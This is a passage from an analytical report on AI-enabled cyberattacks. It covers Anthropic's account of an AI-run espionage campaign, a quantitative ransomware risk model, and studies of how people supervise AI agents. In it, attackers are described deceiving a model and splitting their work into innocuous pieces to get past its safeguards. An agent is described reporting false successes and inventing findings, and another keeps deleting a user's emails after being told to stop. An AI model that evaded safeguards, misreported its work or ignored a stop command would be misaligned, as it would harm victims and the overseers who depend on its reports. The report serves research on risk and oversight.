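Some of the harm also came before the approval. In Anthropic's example of a theft from a database, the agent logged in with stolen credentials, went through the user accounts, created a hidden account for later access and sorted what it had found. The operator then reviewed the results and approved what to take. Guru and colleagues report that a person directed the final download to the attackers' own machine, and they infer that the operator kept control of the consequential decisions. That is true from the attacker's point of view, but a victim would probably also think it consequential that an intruder had read its records and created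 a way back in, and the AI did both without stopping for approval.

Anthropic describes no case of an operator refusing to go ahead. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in written evidence that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at various points (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026, the transcript of a December 2025 hearing). But the attackers designed the scaffolding and chose where a person would decide, so the approval points do not show whether the agent would have failed without human approval. Some later attacks ran without any.

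### Minutes of review for hours of work

Anthropic gave timings for two pieces of work. In the table, the lowest share is calculated from the shortest review and the longest AI work, and the highest share from the longest review and the shortest AI work.

| Work | AI's time | Operator's time | Operator's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw, breaking in and looking around | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 0.8 to 14 percent |
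| Searching a database and sorting the contents | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 1.4 to 14 percent |

The operator's share is about 4 or 5 percent in the middle of these ranges. Anthropic estimated that humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of the campaign's total effort, but that figure measures something different.

In evidence to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham explained the higher figure as a share of tasks. Claude automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks, and in the remaining 10 to 20 percent people reviewed its output or gave it directions. People's share of the tasks can be much larger than their share of the time. In an invented example, an AI does 17 of a campaign's 20 tasks and a person does the other three, or 15 percent. If each AI task takes an hour and each human task takes ten minutes, the person supplies half an hour out of seventeen and a half,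 or about 3 percent of the time.

The higher estimate also covers the whole campaign, including the choice of targets at the start, whereas the timings cover only two stretches in the middle. Neither figure seems to include the work of building the scaffolding, which Klein called the most labour-intensive part. Including it would make the human share larger, perhaps a lot larger.

Anthropic did not explain how it measured the review times. A provider can see how much time passed between the agent's report and the operator's next instruction, but not whether the operator spent it reading the report, checking it with other tools or doing something else. The timings are therefore better evidence of how long the agent waited than of how carefully anyone supervised it.

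Short reviews let one person supervise many attacks. An operator who spends ten minutes on every two hours of AI work could keep about a dozen attacks going at once. Graham preliminarily estimated that the AI did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager, and Klein gave CyberScoop a similar figure. No operator could have approved the agent's actions one at a time, because at its busiest it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first published the rate as "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.

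### Why the operators had to check

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham added that Claude sometimes reported success when it had failed. AI researchers call such errors hallucinations.

These errors matter to an attacker because the operator uses the agent's report to decide what to do next. An operator who acts on an invented password wastes time, and a series of failed logins may alert the victim. A spy agency that receives public documents labelled as secrets has gained nothing and may not know it. An operator can quickly check a password by trying it, but judging whether a document was ever secret takes someone who knows the subject.

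The errors therefore gave the victims some accidental protection. Anthropic reported that the attackers had to validate every claimed result carefully, and Graham gave evidence that this extra checking limited the operation's effectiveness. Toby Murray, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, wondered in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) whether the invented results explained why so few of the 30 attempted intrusions succeeded. His explanation is plausible, but the targets may simply have had good defences, or Anthropic may have closed the accounts before the attackers could finish. There is also no baseline against which to compare the success rate.

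The published timings show that an operator sometimes spent as little as two minutes reviewing hours of work, which is hard to reconcile with careful validation of every result. The operators may have done most of their checking at other times, or they may have approved much of the work without checking it. Anthropic's account isn't enough to determine which happened, and research from early 2026 on how well people review AI work is a better guide to which is more likely.

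The same uncertainty explains why two descriptions of the campaign sound so different. CyberScoop counted at least four steps at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to work, and described "constant human validation and review". Anthropic described human involvement in the same steps as "minimal direct engagement". Four to six decisions are few compared with thousands of requests, but people made them at every point where the attack could become more serious.

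### How Anthropic stopped the campaign

The attackers' supervision of the AI did nothing to end the attack. One of Anthropic's automated detection systems flagged suspicious activity, and its staff began investigating. Over the next ten days, they banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They also shared technical traces of the attack with partners, including other AI developers, to make it harder for the attackers to continue elsewhere.

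Anthropic detected the campaign late compared with how fast the agent worked. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company had detected it within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. The investigation took another ten days, so some accounts may have stayed open for more than three weeks. In Anthropic's examples, the break-in and the database theft together took at most about ten and a half hours, including the human review, and two weeks is about 32 times as long.

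Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman, asked why the attack had taken so long to detect. Graham answered that the attackers had hidden where their traffic came from, split the work into pieces that looked harmless on their own, and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. They had also spread the work over many accounts, and a provider cannot see the pattern until it works out that the accounts are linked. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. A shorter campaign against fewer targets might have finished unnoticed.

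The bans could not undo the successful intrusions. Anthropic's report describes stolen data, although heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* summarised Anthropic as reporting that the attack had ultimately been "prevented". The report also mentions evidence that the attackers handed their continuing access to other teams after getting the information they wanted. Banning an attacker's Anthropic account cuts off their AI agent but doesn't close a hidden account on a victim's network, which stays open until the victim finds it. The notices to victims therefore mattered at least as much as the bans. Anthropic did not publish when each victim received its notice or whether the intruders were still inside by then.

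Afterwards Anthropic improved its automated filters and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Graham argued that the company could intervene only because the attackers had used its service.

### What outside researchers doubted

Many security researchers criticised the report, most often because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations use to look for the same intruder in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that there was "nothing in the report" in terms of actionable intelligence. Murray pointed out that organisations reading the report could not tell whether they had been victims too.

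Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. His reply answers the suspicion that there were no indicators to share, but private sharing doesn't help a chemical manufacturer that has no such agreement and that Anthropic failed to identify as a target. Publishing indicators is quite normal. The Stack noted that the security company Volexity had done so in an October 2025 report on another suspected Chinese group that used AI. Critics quoted by The Stack also complained that Anthropic had not listed the attackers' techniques in the standard vocabulary of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Guru and colleagues partly met that complaint in June 2026 by counting 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

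Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic largely agrees about the techniques, since Graham gave evidence that the campaign produced no fundamentally new ones. A well-defended organisation's alarms should therefore work whether a person or an AI agent sets them off. But the objection does little to challenge Anthropic's main claim, which was about how much of the work one operator could hand over to AI.

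That claim is hard to check. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up compared with ordinary software, how reliable its output was or "how often humans had to intervene". The last point is the most damaging of the criticisms, because anyone who wants to measure the supervision needs a record of the interventions, and Anthropic published only an estimate and two examples.

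Others doubted that the model would have cooperated. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". Murray asked Claude Code for a hacking program, and it refused. But a plain request is a poor test of Anthropic's account, because the company described a well-funded group that worked hard to deceive the model. The extortionist in the August case had also posed as an authorised tester and got extensive help.

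Part of the argument was over how to describe the campaign. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which better describes a campaign with half a dozen human approval points.

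Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had published such models. Anthropic also had a policy interest, and Graham used the case in Congress to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. These interests are good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that either side was wrong about what happened.

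### Who was behind it

Anthropic's full report attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group without explaining why. Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons but said he could not disclose everything. He said the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets were ones that China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham told Congress that they also took lunch breaks on the Chinese schedule.

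Office hours are weak evidence, because anyone can imitate them and several other countries share China's time zone. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it until Anthropic publishes the details. MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic and describes the attackers in its catalogue as having a "likely China nexus". The catalogue entry follows Anthropic's account closely, so it adds little independent support.

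The sceptics also asked why Chinese spies would use an American service that could watch them. The security researcher The Grugq, quoted by The Stack, asked why China's hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would make more sense for a state group to build its own tool. She suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. Graham said they used Claude because American models were the best available. His account is simpler and fits the evidence better, because a group that wanted attention would have had little reason to build a network to hide its traffic.

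By the time of the hearing, some speakers were making stronger claims than Anthropic had. Magaziner told the witnesses that China had launched the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". The written statement of Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, placed the targets "across the United States". Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

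## December 2025: estimating the harm with quantitative risk models

Two attacks are too few to show how much harm AI adds to cybercrime in a year. Anthropic's reports don't cover how many attackers use AI, how often they succeed or what their victims lose. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues estimated these quantities for nine kinds of attack. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risk, led the project, with co-authors from Cisco, RAND, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere.

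They were dissatisfied with if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. These policies don't measure the risk itself, so a developer cannot say how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough. Earlier that year, co-author Adam Swanda had argued alongside Lukošiūtė that tests of a model don't capture real-world risk.

### Six steps and four factors

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general method, which has six steps:

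1. Choose attack scenarios that represent the wider range of risks.
2. Break each scenario into factors that somebody could estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline, the risk when attackers make no significant use of AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurements that give indirect evidence of how much an AI model would help an attacker.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that reached a given level on the indicators.
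6. Combine the estimates, including the experts' uncertainty, into a range for the total harm.

The second step splits the expected yearly harm into four factors that are multiplied together: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Counting attackers and attempts separately distinguishes AI that draws new people into crime from AI that lets existing criminals work faster. Murray and colleagues express all harm in US dollars, although they acknowledge that attacks can also injure or kill people.

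Standard lists of attackers, targets and attack types gave 560 possible combinations. The researchers removed the unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence companies, and favoured attacks that had been common. With help from four cybersecurity experts, they settled on nine.

| | Attacker | Target | Attack | Estimated harm with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
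| 1 | OC1 | Small firms and regional banks | Phishing, then diverting an invoice payment | Higher |
| 2 | OC2 | Organisations with sensitive data, such as clinics and law firms | Entry with bought passwords, then data theft and extortion | Higher |
| 3 | OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 4 | OC3 | Banks, retailers and telecoms companies | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Higher |
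| 5 | OC3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware and data theft | Higher |
| 6 | OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware and data theft | Lower |
| 7 | OC4 | A regional electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| 8 | OC4 | A major electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| 9 | OC5 | A large defence contractor | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Lower |

The researchers also dropped scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. That was sensible for a project about AI, but a rise in seven of the nine scenarios therefore does not imply that AI makes seven-ninths of all cyberattacks worse.

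### Why a single failed step ends the attack

The chance of success is the hardest factor to estimate because an attack has so many parts. Murray and colleagues divided the attack into MITRE's tactics and kept a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. For example, a ransomware gang must be able to run its program on the victim's machines, but it may not need lasting access if it can finish within a day.

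Every remaining tactic is necessary, so the attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. In an invented example, an attacker with a 90 percent chance at each of nine necessary steps has only a 39 percent chance of completing them all. If AI raised the chance at each step to 95 percent, the overall chance would rise to 63 percent. A small improvement at every step can therefore raise the overall chance more than a large improvement at one step.

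The probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, because the experts estimate each one on the assumption that the attacker has completed the previous step. For example, they give an attacker who has already stolen an administrator's password a high chance of moving through the network. If either of two independent methods would complete a step, the model uses the probability that at least one works. For methods with a 40 percent and a 50 percent chance of success, that probability is 70 percent.

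### What the network and the simulation do

Each of the nine risk models is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every node is an uncertain quantity and every arrow means that one quantity depends on another. Arrows run from the AI model's test scores to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the damage and the probability of each attack step. Raising the scores changes all of these quantities, and the network then recalculates the total harm.

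No expert knows any of these values exactly, so each expert gives a best guess and a range. For each value, the researchers fit a curve that is high near the best guess and low towards the ends of the range. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, which means calculating the result many times with values drawn at random. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies them. In an invented example, one run might draw 8 attackers, 300 attempts each, a 3 percent chance of success and $1 million of damage, which gives $72 million. The next might draw 30 attackers, 400 attempts, 12 percent and $1.2 million, which gives $1.7 billion. After 100,000 runs, the spread of totals shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly harm, but not how much the harm might vary from year to year.

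Drawing all the values in a run from one expert keeps that person's estimates together. An expert who thinks AI will transform cybercrime probably gives high estimates for several factors. Mixing those with a sceptic's estimates would hide how much the two disagree about the total.

### The baseline for ransomware against small firms

Murray and colleagues published their full workings for the fifth scenario. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people with roughly $1 million to spend. They use ransomware supplied by a larger criminal business, which takes a share of the ransom. They get in through a flaw the victim has not fixed, copy its data and encrypt its files, then demand money to unlock the files and keep the data private. Their victims have 75 to 250 employees, revenue of $10 million to $50 million and only basic security.

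To estimate the number of attackers, the researchers started with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware in this way. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups and that 40 percent of those groups attack firms of this size, leaving 80. They assumed that 40 percent of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, leaving 32, and that 29 percent of the 32 get in through unfixed flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

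They estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. They got 150 from the labour available to a group, 350 from records of past attacks, and 400 from how many attempts it would take to win about one ransom a month. They chose 200 because they trusted the labour estimate most.

The two preparatory tactics, reconnaissance and resource development, had a probability of 100 percent because without them there would be no attempt to count. The other probabilities were 60 percent for initial access, 50 for execution, 70 for privilege escalation, 85 for discovery, 65 for lateral movement, 90 for collection, 90 for command and control, 85 for exfiltration and 80 for impact, which here means encrypting the files. The product of these probabilities is 6.4 percent.

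A successful attack costs the victim an estimated $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30 percent of victims pay a ransom, and those who do pay $550,000 on average, which adds $165,000 per successful attack. The damage is therefore about $0.8 million, and the baseline comes to:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

As a check, the researchers calculated that victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year if everyone who rents ransomware earned as much as the people in these groups. The analysis company Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. The comparison supports the order of magnitude but little more, because the $600 million depends on the researchers' own estimate of how many such criminals there are.

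The evidence is limited because attackers don't announce their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. Estimates of the mean ransom payment, across firms of all sizes, ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million. One expert reviewed each baseline model. Murray and colleagues tested this kind of review by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, though only mildly to two, which he said were a little high. He also knew that the document might contain false values. The test shows that he read carefully, but a reviewer can notice that a probability is implausible without knowing the correct value.

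### From test scores to changes in risk

The researchers next had to estimate how the factors change when attackers use AI. Nobody has measured this directly, so they needed indirect measures, called key risk indicators. They considered 24 sets of cybersecurity tests and rejected most of them, often because the tests used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model to mark the answers. They kept Cybench, which consists of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

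The researchers assigned one of the two benchmarks to each factor. BountyBench suited initial access because some of its tasks involve attacking public-facing software. Other matches were poor. For example, neither benchmark measures negotiation, so the researchers assigned Cybench to the chance that a victim pays, reasoning that its encryption exercises might indicate how hard the files would be to recover.

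Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had already tried the approach with a single factor in March, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. For the full ransomware model, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty from each test. For each task, they imagined a model that could reliably do that task and any easier one, but usually failed at harder ones. They then estimated, for example, how often a ransomware group with that model would get into a small firm's network.

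The experts estimated each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lay in the range. They first did this alone and wrote down their reasons. They then met online to discuss their disagreements, in a discussion led by people with a record of accurate forecasting, and afterwards gave a second set of estimates alone. This is a form of the Delphi method, which lets experts learn from one another without having to agree.

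The work took weeks or months, so repeating it for the other eight scenarios was impractical, and the researchers used simulated experts instead. They gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five specialists, such as a network defender and an analyst of hacking groups, and asked it to estimate each factor from each specialist's point of view. They used only one round of estimates because a second made little difference. A human expert then checked all the estimates for implausible values.

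The researchers also had to decide which level matched the AI of the time, and their procedure for BountyBench was crude. The best result they knew of was five solved tasks, which they had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and including the 15th would bring the total to 120, so the researchers treated the model as one that could do the 14 easiest tasks. The real model had solved only two of those, along with three much harder tasks. The experts' estimates assume that a model that can solve one task can also solve every easier one, which isn't true of real models.

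### Where people and simulated experts disagreed

Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the damage were sometimes up to 70 percent lower. Because these factors are multiplied together, the totals differed much more. The human experts expected AI to increase the harm by far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

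The human experts also disagreed with one another, and they disagreed more about harder tasks. Some thought AI would increase the number of attackers by bringing in newcomers. Others replied that the main obstacle for a would-be ransomware criminal is gaining the trust of the criminal businesses that supply the software, and that AI can't help much with this. Some thought AI would help criminals collect ransoms by finding more damaging data and writing more persuasive threats, while others pointed out that whether a victim pays often depends on company policy.

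Neither group was fully consistent. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline and had apparently overlooked it. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI model, which makes little sense when that model could also do everything the weaker one could. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did. All five were the same model with different instructions, so their agreement shouldn't count as extra evidence that they were right.

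*Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper from the German research centre CISPA, considers using language models in place of expert panels. It suggests that training on threat reports and academic papers may enable the models to give useful estimates, particularly if they are given the same evidence as human experts. The models would be cheaper than a panel, but their accuracy is harder to check for cyber risk than for ordinary forecasting, where the outcome eventually becomes known. When simulated and human experts disagree about the damage from future attacks, it isn't yet possible to tell whose estimates are closer to the truth.

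### The same attack with AI

The table below compares the baseline for the ransomware scenario with the simulated experts' estimates. "Saturated" refers to a hypothetical AI model that can do every task up to the hardest one the researchers used from each test.

| Factor | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
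| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

These are the most likely values for each factor. The researchers did not ask for new estimates of discovery, collection, command and control or exfiltration, because the attackers already had at least an 85 percent chance of succeeding at each and AI could not add much.

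Multiplying the October 2025 values the same way as the baseline values gives a success rate of about 10 percent and yearly harm of roughly $250 million, nearly two and a half times the baseline. The saturated values give about 13 percent and $560 million. Murray and colleagues do not report these results, and they warn that multiplying most likely values does not give a sound estimate of the total. The results are useful only because they are calculated the same way for all three columns, and they show how several modest changes compound.

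The simulation is the proper calculation, and its results look quite different. With the AI of October 2025, the most likely total is $103 million. Its closeness to the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI adds almost nothing, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution of totals. Most runs include a low value for at least one step, which lowers the whole product, but a few produce enormous losses, so the average is well above the peak.

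The range is more informative than the peak. In the simulation, yearly harm has a 90 percent chance of falling between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a difference of about 200 times. For the saturated model, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The two ranges overlap so much that nobody could tell from a single year's losses which level of AI the criminals had used.

### Results across the nine scenarios

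The simulated experts supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios, so any comparison across all nine depends mostly on them. Average expected harm rose above the baseline in seven scenarios with the AI of October 2025, and the saturated estimates were higher still. The rise was not consistently larger for either amateurs or states.

The largest estimated increase with the AI of October 2025 was for phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts expected AI to help criminals research their victims and write emails tailored to them. This result is one of the least certain, because neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether a model can deceive anyone. Another reason for some doubt is that reported phishing did not visibly surge in 2023, after fluent language models became widely available.

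Estimated harm fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state. This was partly because the simulated experts thought an unreliable AI assistant could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The rest of the fall is an artefact of how they expressed uncertainty. Suppose the baseline damage is probably $1 million but could be $20 million. The small chance of a very large loss pulls the average well above $1 million. If a simulated expert then gives a much narrower range for the damage with AI, the average falls even if the best guess is still $1 million. Murray and colleagues found this problem in several scenarios, so the estimates of AI's effect may also be too low in some of the seven scenarios where harm rose.

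No single factor explained the increases. To compare the factors' contributions, the researchers used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, harm would rise eightfold, with one-third of the increase attributed to the number of attackers and two-thirds to the chance of success. The number of attackers, the chance of success and the amount of damage were each the largest contributor in some scenarios and contributed little in others. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor.

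The study's summary lists execution, impact and initial access as the attack tactics that AI helps most. The detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation. The order varied between scenarios, and in some the estimated chance of initial access fell. A security team could reasonably use this list to decide what to examine first, but it would be a mistake to neglect lateral movement just because the summary omits it.

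The researchers also looked for signs that AI lets attackers take on larger victims. They found none in the ransomware scenarios, where the number of groups attacking small firms rose while the number attacking large firms barely changed. The results for electricity companies were mixed. The number of attackers targeting the larger company rose relative to the number targeting the smaller one, but successful attacks on it grew less.

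### Where the human operator appears

The four factors don't include the operator's supervision. The experts estimated what attackers could do with access to an AI model of a given ability, regardless of whether the attackers asked it occasional questions or set up an agent and approved its work a few times a day. A campaign with six approval points and one with none would get the same estimate if the attackers had the same model.

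The human operator affects the estimates indirectly. The simulated experts had instructions to allow for the time people spend correcting an AI model's errors, and for the errors people miss. In explaining their estimates for initial access, they wrote that frequent mistakes would require human help. For the number of attempts, they argued that someone has to check the AI's output, which limits how many attacks a group can run at once.

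The baseline also depends partly on human labour. The researchers assumed that half of all attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter take ten days. The average is 4.25 days, which they rounded up to five. At that rate, six people working five days a week could make six attempts a week. The researchers halved this because coordinating so many attacks seemed unrealistic for a small group, which gave about 150 attempts a year.

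An agent that works for hours between brief reviews would change this labour calculation. Yet the simulated experts raised the number of attempts only from 200 to 215, or to 250 for the saturated model. The extortion case that Anthropic reported in August 2025 suggests these estimates may be too low. In the baseline, a ten-person group completes about 13 successful attacks a year, whereas a single criminal with an AI agent potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The comparison is imperfect, because that criminal stole data without encrypting it and Anthropic chose to report the case because it was extreme. But it shows that one person can direct far more attacks than the labour calculation allows.

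There are also good reasons why the number might not rise much. Some of the human experts pointed out that a gang that attacks more often attracts more police attention. Ransoms also have to be negotiated, and a negotiator can only deal with so many victims. Murray and colleagues say future work should better measure AI's ability to plan an attack and choose the next step. BountyBench requires some planning, but neither test was designed to measure how long an agent can carry on a real operation without a person to correct it.

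### What the models leave out

The estimates assume that attackers can use all of a model's abilities, as if it had no safeguards. Murray and colleagues justify this by noting that determined attackers could still get round the safeguards of leading models, and that some models can be downloaded without any. They acknowledge that the assumption will become less reasonable as safeguards improve. It also excludes the possibility that a provider notices an attack and closes the account, as Anthropic did twice in 2025.

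The models also don't allow for firms that fix flaws faster or use AI to spot intruders, because the researchers expected attackers to adopt AI sooner. That may be true for a year or two, but a forecast in which every attacker has a saturated model and no victim has improved its defences is probably too pessimistic, at least on this point.

Treating each step as either a success or a failure loses some detail. An attacker might steal only part of the data it wanted, or get into a network but leave traces that cause trouble later. The expert also has to give one probability that covers every use of a tactic. A group may need to move between machines a dozen times, and the first move is often the hardest because the same method then works for the later ones.

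The models also simplify the relationships between the four main factors. If AI makes ransomware more profitable, more criminals will presumably try it, but in the models the number of attackers and their chance of success are linked only because both depend on test scores. One of the modellers defended this choice in reply to a reader's comment on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explaining that statistical methods can represent such links, but somebody would have to estimate how strong each one is, and the experts already had a heavy workload. That is a fair defence for a first attempt, but if profitable attacks do attract more criminals, the omission leads the models to understate the worst outcomes.

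Other omissions also bias the results towards ordinary losses. The researchers favoured attacks with a history, so entirely new kinds of attack made possible by AI do not appear. They considered this acceptable for a forecast of about twelve months. A new attack has no past rate to start from, so estimating its frequency is a different problem from estimating how much an existing attack will grow. The experts also found it hard to judge rare disasters, which can account for much of the average harm. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these separately.

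The test scores are the most visibly outdated part of the estimates. The October 2025 estimates assume that leading models could solve 55 percent of the Cybench exercises tried and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. The BountyBench score was already out of date then, because nobody had published results for newer models. The AI Security Institute's 2026 results show that the best models have since become much better at hacking, so the saturated estimates, which assume a model solves every task, may now be the more relevant ones. But once a model solves every task, a stronger successor gets the same score, so the calculation gives the same estimate for both.

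### The case for publishing uncertain numbers

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now, and describe the results as illustrations that should not be used as forecasts. They think the estimates could still be useful for comparisons, such as judging which kinds of attack or which steps deserve attention first.

This caution may seem to support Goemans and colleagues, who had declined a year earlier to put a number on unacceptable cyber risk because it would imply false precision. A precise number can mislead. Somebody who quotes $103 million without its range understands the risk less well than somebody who knows only that it is very uncertain. A company could also adjust some of a model's dozens of debatable inputs to get a favourable estimate, then use it to justify a release that it has already decided on.

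But avoiding numbers does not remove the uncertainty. Two people can agree that a model brings "significant" risk when one means a 10 percent increase and the other a tenfold one. Once they write down their estimates, they can see whether they disagree about the number of criminals, the chance of breaking in or the size of the ransom, and look for evidence on that point. Murray and colleagues give this as their main reason for publishing. Their human and simulated experts, for example, disagreed mostly about quantities and hardly at all about the chance of success.

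They also point to other dangerous industries. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. A regulator can enforce a numerical limit like that. Nuclear power and aviation took decades to move from verbal judgements to numerical ones, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another paper from the project, recommends that AI companies adopt similar methods. It also warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure. That was a real possibility here, because the study came out within weeks of Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign.

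The comparison with aviation suggests that quantitative risk limits could work for AI, but not that they will work soon. Aircraft makers can test the same part thousands of times, whereas criminals adapt and AI models change within months. A limit of one failure in a billion hours would be meaningless for AI misuse at present, because no available method could show whether a developer had met it.

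The strongest argument for quantitative estimates is that they can turn out to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses stay flat, its developers have to explain why. Murray and colleagues predict that once AI models can complete all of BountyBench, ransomware groups of the kind in scenario five or six will each carry out substantially more attacks, enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. They also plan to publish predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without AI. Those experiments would test predictions more clearly than crime statistics, which change for many reasons while the AI models keep improving. They would also be the first direct check of the estimates from human and simulated experts against real results.

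## Early 2026: what people catch and miss when they supervise AI agents

Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign does not establish how carefully the operators checked their agent's work. In 2026, researchers measured how well other people, mostly programmers and office workers, supervise AI agents on ordinary jobs. Their results give some idea of what a quick human review can achieve.

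### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can reliably reduce the risk from an AI system only if they can change what the system does, know enough to see when and how to intervene, control their own actions (which includes being able to stay attentive), and intend to reduce the risk. The operator of an attacking agent may meet the first three conditions but does not intend to reduce the risk.

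A supervisor who wants to prevent harm needs time, understanding, trustworthy information, authority and a working way to stop the system. Time runs short first. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative set of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. The agent could take 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted area where it needs no permission. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user, and reading them at 30 seconds each would take six hours.

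A reviewer with enough time may still not understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, notes that approval prompts show a command but not its effects. A request to run a short script can look routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

Many supervisors therefore rely on the agent's own summary, which may be wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research on agents whose reports conceal failures in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by AI alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with AI help could be clearer and took less effort.

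The reviewer also needs the authority to act. The European Union's AI Act requires a way to halt high-risk systems, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the reviewer must be willing to intervene and must still have a suitable way to do so.

Finally, a supervisor has to be able to stop the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the model to read. An approval point in the scaffolding would have held back each deletion until she agreed to it.

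### What aviation and medicine had already found

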